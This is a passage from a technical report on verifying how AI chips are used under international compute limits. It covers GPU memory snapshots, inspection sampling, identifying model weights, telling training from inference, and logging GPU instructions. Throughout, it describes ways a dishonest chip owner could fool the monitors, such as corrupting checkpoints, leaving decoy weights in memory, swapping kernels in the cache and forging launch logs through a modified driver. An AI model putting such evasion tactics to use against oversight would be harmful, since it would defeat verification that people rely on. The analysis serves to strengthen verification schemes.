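The system was also slower with more GPUs, taking 13 seconds to checkpoint a small model on one A100 and 55 seconds on four. It could not checkpoint jobs spread over several servers because NVIDIA's tool did not support the library that GPUs use to communicate. *Foundry* (2026) reports that the driver still does not support memory shared between processes, so it cannot directly checkpoint a model running on several GPUs.

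*PhoenixOS* (Wei, Huang et al., 2024) achieved much shorter pauses by copying the GPU's memory while the GPU kept working. It uses copy-on-write, which CPUs support in hardware but GPUs do not. The system first pauses the job for about 100 milliseconds so that running kernels can finish. It then checks the arguments of each new launch command to predict which parts of memory the kernel will change. If the kernel is about to overwrite a part that has not yet been saved, the system copies that part first.

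This reduced the delay from 3.2 seconds to 185 milliseconds when Wei and colleagues copied 72 GB while training the 13-billion-weight model Llama 2 13B. The duplicates never needed more than 2 GB of spare GPU memory. With no spare memory, the delay grew by at most 9%.

This method would need changes before a Verifier could rely on it. Extra code in the kernels checks each prediction, and if a wrong one has spoiled the checkpoint, the system discards the checkpoint and starts again with the GPU stopped. Wrong predictions are rare in ordinary software, and in a separate test of 804 kernels, only one caused a failure. But a Prover could deliberately write kernels that cause wrong predictions, spoil the checkpoint, and use the extra time to remove the weights. The Verifier would at least need a record of every failed attempt.

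The 185-millisecond figure also depends on when the checkpoint is taken. Wei and colleagues took theirs at the start of a training step, when kernels write only temporary results. Near the end of a step, kernels update the weights, so the system has to duplicate more data. A monitor that interrupts at random will sometimes do so during these updates. Waiting for the next step to begin would reduce the copying, but the monitor would have to trust the Prover's software about when that happens.

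Newer systems reduce the overhead in other ways. *GoCkpt* (2025) spreads one checkpoint over several training steps and assembles a consistent version on the host, which reduced interruptions by 86.7% compared with the best earlier systems. A Verifier would have to trust or recheck that assembly, since the final version doesn't come directly from the GPU. *Concordia* (2026) has the GPU find which parts of memory have changed and saves only those. With one small change in a 256 MB region, this took 0.56 milliseconds, compared with 111 milliseconds on the CPU. The method suits inference, where the weights stay the same, but would help little in training, where almost every weight changes at each step.

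A chiplet under the HBM might avoid some of these problems. It would receive every write command, so it could list the blocks that changed during a snapshot and read them again at the end. It would not need to predict anything from launch arguments, but it would still need a short pause for the final read.

### What the pauses cost

Reading all 192 GB of the reference accelerator's memory takes 24 milliseconds at full speed, but hashing it takes about two seconds at an assumed 100 GB/s. A standard hash such as SHA-256 processes its input in sequence, so to reach even that speed the monitor would have to hash many pieces of the memory in parallel and then combine the results.

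Pausing for two seconds every ten days is trivial for one chip, but the chips in a large training run work in step, so when one freezes, the others soon have to wait. If 10,000 chips each take one snapshot every ten days, at independent random times, the run pauses 1,000 times a day, for a total of about 2,000 seconds, or 2.3% of the day.

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that developers might tolerate an overhead of 1–2% typically, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if leaders strongly support the scheme. The 2.3% delay is slightly above the typical range. But the delay grows with the size of the run, and with 100,000 chips it would take up about a fifth of the day, even allowing for overlapping pauses. With CRIUgpu's 51-second freeze, the 10,000-chip run would be paused almost half the time.

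There are several ways to reduce this cost:

- **Resume before hashing.** If the weights take up 40 GB and the chip has as much memory free, it can copy them in about 10 milliseconds and hash the copy while work continues. Stopping the kernels would then take longer than copying. At 185 milliseconds per pause, the PhoenixOS figure, the run of 10,000 chips would lose only 0.2% of the day.
- **Hash less.** Hashing the 40 GB of weights takes 0.4 seconds, but data elsewhere in the memory escapes the snapshot.
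- **Build faster hashing hardware.** A circuit that kept up with the memory would finish in 24 milliseconds. Under the HBM, it would also have to stay within the heat limit.
- **Take fewer snapshots.** This lengthens the gaps between them, so the Verifier has to inspect more chips.
- **Take all the snapshots together.** A single two-second pause would then cover every chip in the run.

Taking the snapshots on all the chips at once looks best for very large runs. Even ten pauses a day would take only 20 seconds in total, or 0.02% of the day, however many chips took part. The Verifier would also get every shard of the model from the same moment. But the monitors need a shared schedule that the Prover cannot discover. They could calculate it from a common secret and synchronized clocks, but a Prover that extracted the secret from one chip could then predict the snapshots on all of them, a risk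 that independent timers avoid.

### How many chips to inspect

In Shavit's scheme, inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes, and look for signs of tampering. Finding one chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose the run. If the Verifier could trust every chip's signed reports, it could collect the hashes remotely without visiting the data centre. Shavit doubts that this would be enough against a determined government, which could use its physical access to disable the monitoring on its own chips.

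The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period, *s*, is

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)] × (*T*ₘ / *T*), where *q* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)).

| Symbol | Meaning | Shavit's example | Larger, current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* | Size of the training run, in FLOPs | 9.9 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| *a* | FLOPs one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 | 2.16 × 10^20 |
| *T* | Length of the run | 365 days | 365 days |
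| *T*ₘ | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days | 30 days |
| *C* | Chips the Prover owns | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| *f* | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *p* | Desired chance of detection | 90% | 90% |
| 365*s* / *T*ₘ | Inspections needed per year | 771 | about 1,900 |

The formula is easier to follow with the numbers from Shavit's example, a projected 280-billion-weight version of the language model Chinchilla. One H100 would need about 115,000 days to train it, so finishing in a year takes 314 chips. These make up 0.314% of the Prover's 100,000 chips. Each has a 95% chance of having taken at least one snapshot in a 30-day period, since 1 − e^(−3) = 0.95. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.298% chance (*q*) of exposing the run, and a 99.702% chance of missing it. After 771 inspections, the chance that all of them have missed it is 0.99702^771, or 10%. Spread over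 the year, this comes to about 64 inspections every 30 days. (The caption of Shavit's table gives 30 days as *T*, but its figures match a 30-day monitoring period and a one-year run.)

The example assumes that any snapshot from the run would be evidence of a violation. If the rule only bans runs above a certain size, snapshots from before the run reached that size don't prove a violation, because the Prover could have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs at least twice as large as the limit, and *H* in the formula covers the second half of the run.

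Chips have become faster and training runs larger since 2023. The larger example uses a run of 10^26 FLOPs and chips that perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip working with 16-bit numbers. The run is about ten times as large as Shavit's, but the Prover has ten times as many chips and each is 2.5 times as fast. The run therefore occupies a smaller share of the chips, and the number of inspections rises to about 1,900 a year.

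As long as that share is small, the yearly number of inspections is about 2.4 times the computation all the Prover's chips could perform in a year, divided by *H*. If the Prover's computing power doubles and the limit stays the same, the Verifier needs twice as many inspections.

The number of inspections needed also depends on how efficiently the run uses its chips. Shavit assumes that every chip works at full speed, which is unrealistic but cautious. At 40% of full speed, the run would need two and a half times as many chips, and about 760 inspections a year would be enough. But training with 8-bit numbers could double the speed of each chip, which would raise the number of inspections from 1,900 to about 3,800 a year.

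Less frequent snapshots have a similar effect. Reducing *f* from 0.1 to 0.03 a day would cut the pauses by 70%, but it would also lower the chance that a chip in the run holds a snapshot after 30 days from 95% to 59%, so the Verifier would need 60% more inspections. Increasing *f* above 0.1 would hardly help, because the chance is already high.

The Prover can't gain much by changing the length of the run. Using fewer chips for longer makes each inspection less likely to find one of them, but also gives the Verifier more time to look. Shavit calculates that even making the run take a hundred times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

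More seriously, several companies could each contribute a few chips to the same run, perhaps because their government ordered them to. The Verifier would then have to treat these companies as one Prover and inspect many more chips. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOPs would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that means 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Detecting only runs of 10^26 FLOPs or more would take about 23,000 inspections a year, or 23 inspectors.

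These numbers cover only chips with working monitors. Shavit expects that some chips would have to be exempt at first, such as those used for climate modelling or teaching, because there is no simple way to tell which chips are training a neural network. A Prover could hide a training run among the exempt chips, and inspecting the others would never find it.

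## Reading a snapshot: which model, and training or inference

A full snapshot of the reference accelerator is 192 GB of unlabelled bytes. After the Verifier picks a stored hash and the Prover produces data that matches it, an examiner has to find the weights in that data, work out which model they belong to, and decide whether the chip was training that model or only running inference.

### Finding the weights

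GPU memory contains few clues to its layout. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that machine learning software keeps its description of a model in the host's memory and leaves only buffers of raw numbers on the GPU. The buffers sit one after another, so a long run of numbers could be one large matrix or several small ones.

Their forensic system, AiP, therefore needs a copy of both memories. It works in five steps:

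1. In the host's memory, AiP finds the Python program that runs the model, and the list Python keeps of its own objects.
2. It searches the list for an object that looks like a neural network and reads the name, shape and location of each layer's arrays.
3. This description often has no direct link to the numbers, so AiP searches for lower-level records that have the same names and shapes and do contain a link.
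4. It discards records that the program no longer uses or whose links lead nowhere valid.
5. It copies the numbers from the GPU's memory and rebuilds the model on another machine, where the examiner can run it.

AiP recovered all 30 models in the main test, and each rebuilt model scored exactly the same as the original. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours. AiP also worked on two models that were still training, using ten snapshots of each, taken five minutes apart. But the largest model had only 94.6 million weights, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

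Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Zen*, describe a successor called ZEN that handles language models as large as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights. ZEN also recovers the model's code from the host's memory. It then compares the code and architecture with a library of seven base models, and it matched all 21 test models to the right one. (Seven of the 21 were the base models themselves.)

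ZEN's comparison ignores the values of the weights, so it identifies a family of models rather than a particular one. The library contained Llama 2 but not Llama 3, so Llama 2 counted as the correct match for Llama 3. Identifying the family would help an investigator looking for borrowed code, but not a Verifier that needs to know whether the chip held the exact model somebody tested.

Both systems assume the Prover uses common software such as PyTorch, but a government could write its own. A monitor under the HBM also has no access to the host's memory, so the examiner would need another way to find the weights.

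One option is a log from the memory allocator, the software that decides where each array goes. *Accurate GPU Memory Prediction for Deep Learning Jobs through Dynamic Analysis* (Shi and Elkhatib, 2025) explains that PyTorch's allocator requests large segments of GPU memory and divides them into blocks. A log of each block's address, size and lifetime would serve as a map of the memory, though the Prover's own software would write the log.

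In Shavit's scheme, the examiner could also match the compiled code saved with the snapshot to source code from the Prover, then analyse where that code places the weights. If the Prover withholds the source, the examiner might still learn something from the compiled code. In *NeuroScope*, Wu, Zou and colleagues reverse engineered a neural network that a closed-source compiler had compiled, but their method is for small edge devices.

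Shavit also suggests fixing the layout in advance. A server that the Verifier trusts would check where the code stores the weights and then sign the code, and the chip would run only signed code. This would make the examiner's job much easier, but developers would need a new signature whenever they changed the code.

A false map cannot make a named model's weights appear in a snapshot that lacks them. A Prover that labels 40 GB of hidden weights as temporary workspace is harder to catch. The examiner should therefore ask for an explanation of every region and test some of the explanations.

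### Matching the weights to a known model

The easiest case is inference with an unmodified model. The Prover names a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and the examiner compares it with the snapshot byte by byte. However, the Prover will often have split the weights across chips, changed their number format or reordered them.

Suppose eight chips share the 16,384 by 16,384 matrix from earlier, with 2,048 columns each. Each chip then holds a 67 MB shard, with 4,096 bytes from every row. The shard's hash has no useful relationship to the hash of the whole matrix, so the Verifier can't compare the two. The Prover has to disclose how it split the model, and the checking software has to split the checkpoint the same way. Shavit notes that a shard is useless to the Verifier on its own, because the Verifier doesn't know the values of the other shards or even how many there are.

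The software can also handle changes in number format. Developers often round weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 bits for inference. If the Prover discloses the rounding method, the software can round the original checkpoint the same way and look for an exact match. Two slightly different checkpoints can produce the same rounded weights, so a match establishes which rounded model was on the chip, but not always which original it came from.

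Reordering a model's hidden units changes the bytes without changing what the model computes. Hidden units are intermediate values between two stages of arithmetic, and a typical layer in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 of them. If a developer swaps two units in the first stage and makes the same swap in the second, the output stays the same. An honest Prover can disclose the new order. If the Prover doesn't, the examiner needs a statistical test.

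*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in another. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 usually pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If both started from independent random weights, the pairing is random. The test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong.

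Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models pairwise and identified all 69 related pairs. The developers of one model, Llemma, had started from a version of Llama 2 and trained it on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The test found no relationship between the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which shows how much ZEN's notion of a family differs from one based on shared weights.

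Shuffling the hidden units defeats this test, so the researchers built a second one. In each layer of many language models, a developer apparently has to shuffle two matrices in the same way to preserve the output. The second test pairs the units once using each matrix and checks whether the two pairings agree. It still worked after the researchers replaced individual layers with newly trained ones. Its results behaved like p-values in experiments, but this isn't mathematically guaranteed. The examiner also has to run text through the model, which requires all the shards.

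*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compares models one pair of matrices at a time, without running them. The method starts with the table of numbers each model uses to represent tokens. It finds the rotation that best maps one model's table onto the other's, checks whether that rotation is a reordering, and calculates a p-value. The method made no errors on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models, but Zhang and Goldstein concede that some combinations of changes might evade it.

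Other researchers reduce the weights to a short fingerprint. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a fingerprint that stays stable after further training, rounding and pruning (removing some of the weights). But *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that similarity scores from two older weight-based fingerprints fell clearly for some fine-tuned models, so the choice of method matters.

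These tests can show that two models share an origin, but not that they are identical. If a Prover takes an approved model and trains away its refusal to help with cyber attacks, the result will still test as a relative of the approved model. Only a close comparison of the weights can tell the two models apart. Zhu's and Zhang's groups both define two models as unrelated if they began from different random weights, even if one learned by imitating the other's output. The experiments used complete model files, so nobody knows how well the tests would work on fragments from GPU memory.

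### Training or inference

Training usually needs much more memory than inference. The table shows the memory needed for a model with eight billion weights in a common setup, where most arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers and the Adam optimiser updates the weights.

| Contents | Bytes per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 16 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 16 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 32 GB |
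| Adam's running average of the gradients | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradients | 4 | 32 GB |
| **All training data above** | **16** | **128 GB** |

Training keeps the 32-bit copy because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. It also needs memory for intermediate results, and the amount varies with how much text is in each batch.

Inference needs only the first row, 16 GB, plus a cache of past tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every new token. In Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 131 KB per token, or 1.1 GB for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. The remaining 176 GB on the reference accelerator could hold the cache for 1.3 million tokens. A busy inference chip can fill as much memory as a training chip, so the examiner has to look at what the memory contains.

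The optimiser leaves distinctive data. Adam's arrays have the same shapes as the weights, and Shi and Elkhatib use this to identify them in memory logs. One of the arrays holds an average of squared gradients, so it should contain no negative values. Rounding the 32-bit copy of the weights to 16 bits should reproduce the model's working weights, except during an update. An inference program would have no obvious reason to store data with these properties.

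The total also depends on when the snapshot is taken. Training software usually clears the gradients once per step, so a snapshot taken just afterwards might show only 112 GB of the 128 GB in use. Shi and Elkhatib also point out that PyTorch keeps freed memory for reuse instead of returning it to the GPU. Old data can stay there until it is overwritten, so a program that has switched from training to inference might still have optimiser data in its memory.

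### Where the memory test fails

The 16 bytes per weight applies to a whole copy of the model, and one chip may hold much less. If 64 chips each keep all the weights and gradients but divide the other 96 GB between them, each holds 33.5 GB, or about 4 bytes per weight. The examiner would need to know how the chips divided the job, or collect snapshots from several of them.

Developers can also move the optimiser data to the host's memory, leaving at most 32 GB of weights and gradients on the GPU. At each step, the GPU then sends 16 GB of gradients to the host and receives 16 GB of new weights, which takes an eighth of a second in each direction at PCIe speed. A monitor that counts traffic might detect this pattern, but a snapshot could miss it.

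Some fine-tuning needs very little optimiser data. LoRA, a popular technique, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. With 20 million new weights, the data the table lists for training comes to 0.32 GB. The chip then holds about 16.3 GB plus intermediate results, much like a chip running inference. Shavit's scheme is not designed to detect training this small, so the difficulty of telling it from inference matters mostly for rules about modifying existing models.

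Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for a cap on large training runs. In this kind of training, a model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the weights. Some developers generate the answers on separate chips, whose memory contains the same things as an ordinary inference chip's. A single snapshot therefore cannot show that the answers are for training, but two taken an hour apart might, because these chips regularly receive updated weights.

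Compression and encryption can hide the weights. Even lossless compression changes the stored bytes, so a search for the original weights will find nothing until the Prover supplies the decompression program. If the Prover cannot decode a region, the Verifier could treat it as unexplained, as with encrypted memory.

Scientific computing causes the opposite error, a false alarm. A climate simulation stores temperature, pressure and wind speed in large arrays of the same shape, and may keep copies from earlier time steps. An examiner who only counted matching arrays could mistake these for weights and optimiser data. To avoid exempting the chips that do such work, Shavit suggests that every chip could save its memory and code, so that the work can be classified later.

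Petrie and Aarne expect any automatic classifier based on general patterns to raise some false alarms and miss some forbidden workloads. A developer who triggers a false alarm may not want to reveal the real workload, but could show that a different, harmless program triggers the same alarm. A dishonest developer could keep altering a forbidden workload until the classifier accepts it. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but probably not for a government, and some agreements might require everyone to know how it works. Petrie and Aarne also suggest rechecking old records whenever the classifier improves, so that a Prover could never be sure its deception would last. They say someone first needs to assemble examples of permitted and forbidden workloads and measure how well classifiers separate them.

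### What one snapshot proves

If the monitor works, a snapshot proves that certain bytes were in a particular chip's memory at a given moment. This is enough to show that the chip held a forbidden model, which a Prover would struggle to explain.

The snapshot does not prove how the bytes got there. A model's weights are the same whether the Prover trained it, bought it or stole it. Even a complete set of optimiser data could be a copy of somebody else's saved training run, loaded onto the chip and never used. The Verifier has to replay part of the claimed training to establish where the weights came from.

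A snapshot also does not prove that the chip was using the model. An approved model with eight billion weights fills only 16 GB of the reference accelerator's memory, so a Prover could leave it there as a decoy and use the other 176 GB for something else. An examiner who checks only the region that the Prover names would find the right weights. Leftover data can also make the chip appear to be still running a job that ended hours ago.

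Finally, a snapshot gives no direct evidence of what was in memory a minute earlier or later, so a clean one is much weaker evidence than an incriminating one. If a Prover's chips spend 10% of their time on a forbidden model, a single snapshot at a random time has a 90% chance of missing it. More snapshots improve the odds of catching it only if the examiner would recognise the model, which is uncertain if the Prover has disguised the weights.

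## Recording the instructions a GPU was given

A chip that takes one snapshot every ten days can do a lot between snapshots. A continuous record of its instructions could fill those gaps, and Petrie lists GPU instructions among the evidence a guarantee chiplet might collect. "Instructions" can refer to three levels of detail, and only one of them reliably passes through the memory.

### Launch commands, machine code and paths

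Suppose a GPU multiplies two of the 16,384 by 16,384 matrices from earlier. The kernel divides the output into tiles of 128 by 128 numbers and assigns a block of 256 threads to each tile. The GPU runs these threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose members normally execute the same instruction at the same time.

| Level | What the record contains for this job | Does it pass through HBM? |
|---|---|---|
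| Launch command | Which kernel to run, on 16,384 blocks of 256 threads, with inputs and outputs at which addresses | Only if the driver keeps its commands there |
| Machine code | Every instruction in the kernel | Yes, when the host loads it, but later fetches may come from a cache |
| Path | Which branches each of the 131,072 warps took, and how often it repeated each loop | No, unless extra code writes it to memory |

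A launch command reaches an NVIDIA GPU in four steps, which *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) traces through the company's open driver code:

1. The driver writes the command into a buffer that the GPU can read.
2. It adds the buffer's address and length to a queue.
3. It writes to a "doorbell", which notifies the GPU of new work.
4. The GPU reads the queue entry, then fetches the command from the buffer.

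Graphics programs use the same route as programs written with CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing, according to *VUDA* (2026). So a recorder at this point would capture both. It would have to cover every queue, since the GPU can run work from several at once. The GPU may also carry out the commands in a different order from the one in which they appear.

The buffer may be in HBM or in the host's memory. envytools' *DMA submission to FIFOs on NV4*, part of a reverse-engineered manual for older NVIDIA cards, mentions both options for the areas that control each queue. If the driver puts the buffer in the host's memory, launch commands travel over PCIe to the accelerator die, so a monitor under the HBM never receives them and would have to infer each launch from its effects. In the example, the monitor would observe the GPU reading two arrays of 537 MB and writing a third of the same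 size, which suggests a matrix multiplication but doesn't prove one. Firmware on the GPU or software on the host could record the commands directly.

Machine code is easier, because the host has to copy a kernel into GPU memory before launching it, and a monitor under the HBM could hash the code at that point. Counting how often the GPU uses the code is harder, because the GPU can rerun cached instructions without fetching them from memory again. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) ran a loop of 428 instructions 100,000 times on an A100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU before the H100. At 16 bytes per instruction, the loop takes up less than 7 KB and the chip's instruction cache holds 128 KB, so the GPU could have fetched the loop from memory once and then executed nearly 43 million instructions in every thread.

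The cached code can also differ from the code in memory. When Ivanov and colleagues changed an instruction, they had to empty the A100's instruction cache for the change to take effect. A Prover might therefore launch a forbidden kernel and then overwrite it in memory with an approved one, while the GPU kept running the forbidden one from its cache. A snapshot would then contain only the approved code, but a monitor that recorded every write would have both versions.

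A kernel's execution path depends on decisions made in the registers, so a memory monitor can provide only a guess at that path, based on the data the kernel reads and writes.

### GPUReplay: a record that can run again

*GPUReplay* (2021) describes a system that records a GPU job in enough detail to run it again without the original software. The system was meant to make machine learning on phones and small devices simpler and more secure. Its recorder is a modified GPU driver that logs each access to the GPU's control registers. Just before a job starts, when all its code must be in place, the recorder also copies any memory that may contain code, without needing to interpret it. To find where a job reads its input, the researchers feed in random data and then search the memory for it.

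Each recording was a few hundred kilobytes after compression. The system worked with 33 implementations of neural networks on mobile chips from Arm and Broadcom. One training step for a small network that recognises handwritten digits took 72 jobs and 5,700 register accesses. The researchers replayed each of their main test workloads 2,000 times with random inputs, while other programs competed for memory and processor time. Every result matched a reference answer from the CPU.

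A Verifier could run a record like this on a trusted chip and compare the results, but a large data centre would struggle to meet the method's conditions. The GPU has to run one job at a time, in a fixed order. The replaying chip normally has to match the original exactly, although small patches allowed a recording from one Arm GPU to run on another. *GPUReplay* expects separate GPUs, such as those in data centres, to be harder because they interact with the CPU in more complex ways and have more memory to copy.

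The recording also can't establish by itself which parts of a kernel's code ran, because it contains every branch, including ones the GPU never took. This doesn't matter for replaying a job, because the GPU chooses its branches again from the new data.

### SAGE: checking code without special hardware

A log of loaded code is only as reliable as the software that writes it. Ivanov and colleagues tried to get direct evidence from the GPU that it was running a particular kernel, without using any secret key built into the GPU. Their system, SAGE, relies on timing:

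1. A verifying program runs on the host in an SGX enclave, a type of TEE. It sends the GPU a set of random numbers.
2. A special kernel on the GPU uses these numbers to calculate a checksum of its own code, reading the code in an unpredictable order.
3. The enclave calculates the same checksum and measures how long the GPU takes to answer.
4. If the answer is correct and on time, the enclave and the GPU agree on a secret key.
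5. The special kernel checks a hash of the user's kernel and launches it.

The checksum kernel occupies all of the GPU's processors and registers, and its designers tried to make it as fast as the hardware allows. An attacker who changes the code should therefore either get a wrong answer or take longer to produce the right one.

On an A100, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. Adding one instruction that does nothing raised the time to at least 0.4966 seconds, so the check detected it, by as little as 0.2 milliseconds. About 0.5% of honest attempts would also exceed the limit and have to be repeated. Once SAGE was running, it added less than 5% to the running time of kernels that took longer than about 14 milliseconds.

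The kernel in that test lacked one of SAGE's main protections. An attacker could run altered code in one part of memory while calculating the checksum from an intact copy elsewhere. To prevent this, SAGE's full design has the kernel rewrite one of its own instructions on every pass through the loop. But reloading the changed instruction slowed the GPU to 75% of its peak speed, which leaves an attacker some room to add instructions without causing a delay. The researchers could restore full speed with an extra inner loop, but the enclave then needed 39 minutes on an Intel processor to calculate the expected answer, which they considered too long to be practical.

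SAGE also assumes that the attacker controls the software remotely and cannot change the hardware. The enclave must know the exact GPU model and clock speed. A Prover that owns the machine could secretly install a faster GPU, pass the challenge to it, and return the answer in time. It could also attack the SGX enclave physically, as researchers have done. SAGE is therefore more convincing as protection for a cloud customer than as a check on a hostile data-centre owner.

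### WarpGuard: following every warp

Even unmodified code can take a path its author never intended. In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first system to check the paths of a CPU program and its GPU kernels together. Most of the team works at NVIDIA, and one member is at the University of Oxford.

WarpGuard inserts recording code into each kernel before it runs. This code runs at the start of every basic block, a sequence of instructions with no branches except at the end. One thread writes a 16-byte record for the whole warp, giving the position of the block, the processor and warp number, and which of the warp's 32 threads are active. If the threads take different paths at a branch, the GPU runs the two groups in turn, and each group produces its own records. A checking program then compares each step with a map of all the jumps the kernel's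 code allows.

For each launch, WarpGuard also records a hash of the kernel, the number of blocks and threads, and the point in the CPU program that issued the command. The researchers designed the system to cover five classes of attack:

- **Hijacking the CPU program.** The attacker exploits a bug to make the program jump to the wrong place.
- **Hijacking a GPU kernel.** The attacker does the same inside a kernel, for example by overwriting the address to which a function should return.
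- **Altering a kernel.** The attacker changes the kernel's code before it reaches the GPU.
- **Swapping kernels.** The attacker replaces one approved kernel with another. A robot might run the wrong approved model and fail to notice an obstacle.
- **Changing the launch settings.** The attacker changes the number of blocks or threads, so that correct code computes something different.

The experiments covered only part of this list. Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced one attack on a GPU kernel, in which an overflowing buffer redirected the kernel to a function that added 10 to a number instead of 1. WarpGuard detected the illegal jump. The researchers argue from the design that the system would also detect altered kernels, swapped kernels and changed settings, but their prototype only prints the launch records for a person to inspect. The prototype also records the CPU program's path but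 doesn't check it.

The test platform was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices, with 8 GB of memory. Recording slowed it down considerably:

| Workload | Recording every basic block | Recording only function entries |
|---|---|---|
| SPECaccel scientific benchmarks | 2.4 to 128 times slower (mean 39.3) | 1.2 to 113 times slower (mean 26.7) |
| Eight image-processing neural networks | 15.5 to 120 times slower | 1.9 to 6.9 times slower |

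Inserting the recording code caused much of the delay. One benchmark that normally took 0.56 seconds spent 63.7 seconds on this step alone. Programs that ran the same few kernels for a long time slowed down much less. Even so, the smallest slowdown for a neural network was 1.9 times, far above the 20% overhead that Petrie and Aarne thought developers might accept with strong support from their leaders.

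Dedicated hardware would be faster. Some CPUs can already record their paths with less than 5% overhead, but Lindenmeier and colleagues know of no public equivalent for NVIDIA GPUs. The volume of data would still be a problem. One benchmark produced 2.52 billion records, or about 40 GB. In the matrix example, if each warp runs its main loop 512 times and writes one record each time, the path takes up 1.07 GB. A chip that performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second would finish that multiplication in only about 3.5 milliseconds.

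The GPU could hash the path instead of storing it, but then the Verifier would need to know which hashes are valid. The researchers say working out the valid hashes in advance can be infeasible for arbitrary inputs. It might be practical for ordinary matrix kernels, where the path usually depends on the sizes of the matrices rather than the numbers in them.

The main obstacle to using WarpGuard against a hostile Prover is that the system relies on the operating system, the GPU drivers, CUDA and its own recording program being trustworthy. That assumption makes sense for a robot whose owner wants to detect outside attackers, but a Prover controls all of this software on its own machines. It could install a driver that runs a forbidden kernel and sends the Verifier a perfect set of records for an approved one.

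The prototype's kernel hash would also need to be stronger. It uses FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash not designed to resist deliberate forgery. Lindenmeier and colleagues say in one place that the hash covers each instruction's position and type, and in another that it covers all of the instruction's bytes. If it covers only position and type, an attacker could change a constant inside an instruction without changing the hash.

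### How large the log would be

Path records are too large to keep for long, but launch records might be manageable. Petrie and Aarne guess that each chip would produce ten one-kilobyte launch records a second, which comes to 1 GB/s for 100,000 chips.

Measured launch rates are often much higher. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) counts about 323 launches for each step in which Llama 3.1 8B generates text, or about 10,000 a second at 31 steps a second. The rate also varies widely between two of the benchmarks in the WarpGuard study, which were timed without recording.

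| Workload | Launches per second | Log per chip at 1 KB each | Log for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne's assumption | 10 | 10 KB/s | 1 GB/s |
| Benchmark with long kernels (1,000 launches in 17.8 s) | 56 | 56 KB/s | 5.6 GB/s |
| The example multiplication, repeated without a break | 284 | 284 KB/s | 28 GB/s |
| Llama 3.1 8B at 31 steps a second | 10,000 | 10 MB/s | 1 TB/s |
| Benchmark with short kernels (7,901 launches in 0.56 s) | 14,000 | 14 MB/s | 1.4 TB/s |

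The assumption of ten kernels a second therefore looks too low by a factor of about 30 for large matrix multiplications and a factor of a thousand for some inference. For large training runs, the factor is probably closer to 30. *Chopper* (2025), a study of inefficiency in training language models, found that launch overhead matters less as batches get larger and the texts in them get longer. With more data per kernel, each kernel usually runs for longer, so the GPU needs fewer launches per second.

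At 10 MB/s each, 100,000 chips produce 86 petabytes of records a day, which would be impractical to send to a Verifier. But one kilobyte per launch is a high estimate. A 32-byte hash can identify the kernel, and the numbers of blocks and threads take 24 bytes. The arguments can also be short. Doubleword's *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* gives the example of a kernel that adds two arrays, which needs only three addresses and a length, or about 30 bytes. A simple launch record could therefore take less than 100 bytes.

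Repetition reduces the volume much further. The layers of a language model usually have the same structure, and *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a tool for predicting inference speed, uses this to estimate the time for a whole step by multiplying the time for one layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with about ten kernels each, plus three kernels that run once per step. A compressed log could work like this:

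1. The monitor saves one full record for each of the 13 distinct launches, which takes 13 KB.
2. For the rest of the first step, it saves only what changes from layer to layer, mainly the addresses of the weights. At 30 bytes per launch, this adds about 10 KB.
3. Later steps use the same weights and mostly the same buffers. If a step matches the pattern, the monitor records the repetition and a few changed values, in perhaps 100 bytes.

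At 31 steps a second, the log then grows by about 3 KB/s, less than Petrie and Aarne assumed. The monitor still has to compare every launch with the pattern before it counts a repetition. This comparison is also useful, because any extra launch breaks the pattern and appears in the log in full.

Real services are less regular, because users send prompts of different lengths and some models route different tokens to different groups of weights. Developers also use CUDA Graphs, a feature that stores a series of launches and starts them all with one command. According to *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026), CUDA Graphs work for fixed sequences but cannot capture decisions that a language model's software makes while generating text. A recorder has to save the contents of each graph as well as the command that starts it, or hundreds of kernels could appear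 in the log as one launch.

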